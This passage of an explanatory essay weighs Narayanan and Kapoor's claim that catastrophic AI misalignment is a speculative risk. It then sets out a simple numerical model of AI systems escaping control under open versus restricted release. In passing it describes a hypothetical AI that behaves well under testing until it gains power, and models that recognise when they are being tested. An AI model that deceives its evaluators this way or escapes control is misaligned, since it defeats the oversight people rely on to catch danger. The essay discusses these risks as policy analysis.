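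Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Similarly, astronomers once gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. In their view, an AI would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail early. A system that deliberately behaved well until it had power would pass those tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to look for it. Detecting deception is harder if models recognise when someone is testing them, as many now seem to.

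If the risk of AI systems escaping control is real, the number of dangerous systems matters as much as the quality of the defences. Suppose 100 organisations each run a system with a 0.1% chance a year of escaping control, and society's defences stop 90% of escapes from becoming irreversible disasters. The risk of such a disaster would be about 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. If open release raised the number of organisations to 1,000, the defences would have to stop 99% of escapes to keep the risk the same.

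Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the two numbers are connected, because wider access to AI gives defenders better tools and lets more researchers find flaws. On these figures, restricting the systems to 100 organisations would backfire only if it caused the defences to stop fewer than 90% of escapes.
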